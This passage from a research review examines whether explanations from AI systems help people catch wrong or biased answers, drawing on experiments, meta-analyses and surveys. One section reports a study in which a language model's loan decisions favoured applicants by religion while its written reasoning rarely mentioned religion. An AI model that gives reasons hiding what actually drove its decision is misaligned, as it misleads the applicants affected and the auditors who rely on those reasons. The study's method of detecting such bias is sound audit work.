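*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that studies of people using such explanations still focus on trust and reliance, and that few measure the quality of decisions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did measure it in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by testing whether university students would catch an AI's wrong answers, though they did not plant any bias.

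In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw a written explanation or a heatmap. Only the explanations raised their confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

The second experiment divided 100 students into five groups of 20. Each student solved ten puzzles, and in the four groups with AI help, the AI was right about six and wrong about four. One of these groups read a written explanation with each answer, and another saw the probability the AI assigned to every option. A third experiment used logic questions from the American law school admission test, with 80 students in four groups. The table shows how often students accepted the AI's correct answers, and how often they replaced its wrong answers with the right ones:

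| What students saw with the AI's answer | Visual puzzles: accepted correct answers | Visual puzzles: fixed wrong answers | Logic questions: accepted correct answers | Logic questions: fixed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the visual puzzles, each group had 80 chances to fix a wrong answer. Students with explanations fixed 13, and students with probabilities fixed 30. The test across all four AI groups narrowly missed significance (p = .055). In the revised version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues call the difference descriptive and conclude that no format significantly improved accuracy over the AI's answer alone.

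The two groups also saw different mistakes, because the explanation group's answers came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probability group's came from a network trained on this type of puzzle. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore be due to one set of mistakes being easier to spot. Cohen and colleagues did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed, and groups of 20 are too small for a firm conclusion.

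The order reversed on the logic questions, where students with explanations answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 47.0% for those with probabilities and 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. These differences in accuracy were statistically significant. The evidence on fixing errors is less clear. The paper prints the same test statistic for fixing errors as for accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake, and it does not compare individual groups on fixing errors.

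Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, which also makes the explanations easier to check. The AI's probabilities were less informative on these questions because it was often very confident in wrong answers. Even with explanations, students failed to fix more than half of the AI's errors.

When a language model explains its answer to a logic question, a student can check the whole argument on the page, but a recruiter who reads why the model rejected Todd Baker can't tell from that explanation how it would respond to the same résumé under the name Tamika Williams.

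### Highlighted words, internal features or altered inputs

An attribution might reveal what the written reasons omit, by highlighting words such as the candidate's name or by identifying features inside the network that respond to race or gender. None of these studies gave such attributions to people judging a recent language model. The biography experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues tested highlighted words, but with models trained for that task.

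Karvonen and Marks looked for internal features in a few models by estimating which ones most affected the choice between "yes" and "no". Features related to race or gender seemed more common in models that later showed more bias. However, the study covered few models, the analysis could be run in many ways, and attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

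Altering the input requires no access to the model's internals. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the procedure for decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes features that might matter. For each feature, software writes one version of an application that emphasises it and another that removes or reduces it, then compares the decisions. The effect is

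$$\Delta = \frac{|D^+| - |D^-|}{n}$$

where $D^+$ contains the applications accepted only with the feature, $D^-$ contains those accepted only without it, and $n$ is the number of pairs. If the model approves 200 of 2,500 loan applications only with the feature and 107 only without it, the effect is 93 / 2,500, or about 3.7 percentage points. The software reports a hidden bias if the effect is statistically significant and the reasoning cites the feature in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

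In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications that differed only by a sentence about religion, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. The method also found preferences that nobody had specified in advance, such as one for formally written loan applications.

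Arcuschin and colleagues checked the method by instructing a model to apply certain biases. The method caught 34 of the 40 biases that the model left out of its reasoning and correctly excluded all 40 that appeared there openly.

This approach does not depend on a reader noticing something odd in an explanation, but it can't find a bias that the model doesn't propose. An edit may change more than the intended feature, and a quality check rejected 42% of the proposed features for reasons like this. The method also needs many applications to test.

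The software discards effects that the model's reasoning mentions, so an auditor concerned with unequal treatment should also look at the effects before this step. Even a statement that ethnicity is irrelevant counts as a mention, so the software can leave ethnicity off the list of hidden biases for a model like Grok while the model's decisions still vary with ethnicity. Arcuschin and colleagues let the auditor judge whether a detected factor is unfair or a legitimate but unstated reason for the decision.

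## What reviews and pooled experiments add

Cohen and colleagues got different results for written explanations on logic questions than on visual puzzles. When the results of small experiments conflict like this, pooling many experiments can show whether explanations help on average. But the pooled results mostly measure how accurate people's decisions were, which is little evidence of whether they noticed a faulty variable.

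### Average gains with and without explanations

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI. To compare such different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly

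$$g \approx \frac{\text{average with AI} - \text{average of the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}$$

with a correction for small samples. If people alone get 70% of answers right, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.64 means that people with the AI get 76.4% right. The table gives g for two baselines, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Results pooled | Compared with people alone | Compared with people or AI alone, whichever was better |
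|---|---|---|
| All 370 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| 142 with an explanation | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| 228 without one | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

People did better with an AI than without one, but on average worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. In the example above, the gap between 0.62 and 0.65 would be 0.3 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. However, the experiments with explanations may have used different tasks from the experiments without them, which could hide a benefit or a harm.

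Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The researchers cite an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

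The same team has since published a second meta-analysis, limited to generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and again found that people did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

That result is weaker than its p-value suggests. The researchers tested many study characteristics one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and they call these analyses exploratory. They also left out experiments with simple predictive models, so the result provides little evidence about bar charts of a loan model's weights. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

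When explanations increase the gain over people working alone, they may be helping people tell good advice from bad or persuading them to follow an AI that is usually right.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

Suppose a lender's model is right about 85 of 100 applicants, and a biased variable causes five of its 15 errors. A loan officer who accepts every prediction gets 85 decisions right. A second officer recognises the biased variable and corrects those five errors, but her suspicion also leads her to overturn five correct predictions. She also gets 85 right, so comparing the officers' accuracy would not show that only she could tell the lender what is wrong with the model.

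Accuracy can even rise while detection falls. If a third officer would get 70 decisions right alone, and an explanation leads him to accept all of the model's recommendations, his score rises by 15 points but he catches none of the model's errors. In Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment, people were also more accurate when they followed the planted bias.

The 2024 meta-analysis can't separate these cases because the researchers didn't record whether participants identified a faulty variable. They did record, among other things, whether each experiment included an explanation, what kind of task it used and who took part. Experiments in which people were only asked whether they would recommend a model, as in the planted-error studies, would not have qualified because they have no score for the AI alone.

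Some researchers measure appropriate reliance, which is closer to detection and means following the AI when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) started with 729 search results and found only 22 papers that measured this from people's behaviour in a decision-making experiment. Explanations and other interventions improved it in seven studies, worsened it in five, and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 papers studied novices. Even this measure is indirect, since a person can reject a wrong prediction without knowing which variable caused it.

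### When checking is cheaper than solving

An explanation may help only if it saves people effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of doing a task or checking the AI's answer against the ease of accepting it. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will accept the AI's answer without checking it.

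A simplified version of this argument, which is not from the paper, is that checking pays if

$$q \times B > C$$

where $q$ is the chance that the AI is wrong, $B$ is the gain from catching an error, and $C$ is the cost of checking. With an AI that is wrong 20% of the time and a bonus of 50 cents for a correct answer, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. With a bonus of 1 cent, it is worth a fifth of a cent. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by lowering $C$.

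The researchers tested their account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people in pilot studies. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit, and when the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. Overreliance was the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted, which would have been 25% if they had guessed.

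In the first experiment, half of 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the path. The table shows how much the path reduced overreliance. The figures are estimates from a statistical model, not percentages, with 95% credible intervals:

| Maze | Reduction in overreliance |
|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
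| Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |

Only the hard mazes showed a clear benefit. This fits the theory, because a path saves the most work there. But the intervals overlap too much for this experiment alone to establish that the benefit grows with difficulty.

The second experiment varied how hard the explanation was to check. Another 170 people saw the path written out in words, such as "left, left, up, right", next to the maze. They overrelied on the AI more than people who saw the highlighted path, in both medium and hard mazes. In an exploratory analysis, the written path was no better than no explanation. Both paths contained the same information, so the difference must come from how hard the written one was to use.

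In the third experiment, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong suggestion. That is a small group, and the blue line came close to marking the error for them. Software that can detect a path through a wall could also reject the suggestion automatically.

The fourth experiment, with 114 people, varied the bonus for each correct maze. People overrelied less when the bonus was 50 cents than when it was 1 cent. In this new sample, the highlighted path again reduced overreliance in hard mazes, with an estimate of 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36).

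In the last experiment, 76 people could give up part of their pay to see the path. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits (out of a possible 100) for a highlighted path than for a written one.

### A maze and a loan

Fok and Weld (2023) make a similar argument about whole classes of task in *In Search of Verifiability*. They claim that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that how faithfully it describes the model's reasoning is largely irrelevant.

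They compare good explanations to solutions of a well-known kind of mathematical puzzle, which can be hard to find but are easy to check. Colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points match can take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once. Similarly, finding the way out of a maze may take many attempts, while checking a highlighted path means following one line. If the line crosses a wall, the person knows not to trust the path, although the suggested exit might still be correct and reachable by another route.

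A loan decision can't be checked this way, because whether the applicant will repay depends on events that haven't happened yet. A bar chart can show that income raised her score and debt lowered it. A loan officer can check that the bars add up and that each one seems sensible, as was true of the explanation for the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and still not know whether the prediction is correct.

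Fok and Weld tested their claim against 29 published results, asking whether people with the AI's explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone:

| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Did better than both alone | Did better, but also without explanations | Did not do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The maze experiments are one of the five successes. The other four involve answering questions, for example with a passage from a trusted source that contains the answer. The bottom right cell contains all the results on lending and on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, along with the apartment experiments and Nguyen and colleagues' heatmaps.

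The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public. Some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they classified the written arguments for logic questions in an earlier study as not allowing verification, yet such arguments helped the students in Cohen and colleagues' study. If researchers call an explanation verifiable only after it has helped, no result can disprove the theory. The maze experiments are better evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues set the difficulty of both the task and the explanation in advance.

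Neither team claims to explain how people find a biased variable. Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions. They exclude auditing and debugging, where they think a faithful account of the model's reasoning may well be useful. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that SHAP gives users only a rough understanding of a model, and that users can't necessarily tell from it whether a prediction is right.

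An answer can also be correct and still depend on a biased variable. In a maze, a highlighted path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the exit is right, however the AI found it. But if a lender refuses a woman a loan because of her gender and she would have defaulted, checking the prediction would not reveal the discrimination.

Ease of checking may still matter when people judge variables. A reader can dismiss the word "Host" at a glance, but needs outside knowledge to recognise a college or a postcode as a proxy. The maze experiments didn't test whether their finding extends to variables.

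### Biased advice without an explanation

People might also detect a biased model from its answers alone. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people read the symptoms of fictitious patients and decided whether each had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's advice and answered again. One version of the AI was trained on balanced data, and the other was trained on data with too many cases of dengue, a problem called class imbalance, which made its advice favour dengue.

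The researchers measured how well people used the advice with two ratios:

$$\text{self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{right answers that met wrong advice}}$$

$$\text{AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{wrong answers that met right advice}}$$

Someone who always knew whom to believe would score 1 on both. Imbalance made people worse at adjusting their reliance to the quality of the advice, while the balanced AI helped them improve over time. The AI's bias also combined with people's tendency to give too little weight to how common a disease is, so a person who already overestimates the chance of dengue gets advice that makes the error worse.

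These results are closer to a failure to correct for the bias than to detection of it. The ratios can't show whether participants recognised that the AI favoured dengue. Before the experiment, von Felten and colleagues suggested that hearing the same diagnosis repeatedly might make people doubt the advice. But someone who then rejects every diagnosis of dengue will reject the correct ones too.

There is better evidence that people reject a model when its errors are obvious. Adebayo and colleagues' participants rejected the dog classifier trained on wrong labels, although they also had heatmaps. They could check its answers with almost no effort, but lay people can't check a dengue diagnosis in the same way.

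### How seldom researchers test explanations on people

Most explanation methods may never be tested this way. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of scientific papers and found 18,254 on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases that suggested testing on people. The researchers read those, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 described a human evaluation, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

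The true share is probably higher, because the search for human testing was narrow. It required "human", "user" or a similar word almost directly before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". It did not include "user study" or "participants", so an abstract reporting "a user study with 200 participants" would not have counted. Vasconcelos and colleagues' abstract describes five studies with 731 people but contains none of the required phrases. It doesn't mention "explainable AI" or "XAI" either, so the paper would probably not have been among the 18,254.

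Nobody on the team read the roughly 18,000 papers that the second search left out. If one in 20 of them had tested an explanation on people, the total share would be about 5.6% instead of 0.7%. Suh and colleagues respond that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at only 7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which evaluated their method with users. The two sets of papers differ, but most papers in both had no human test.

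The tests that do exist are often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was plainly worse. Participants could answer either question without looking for a fault in the model.
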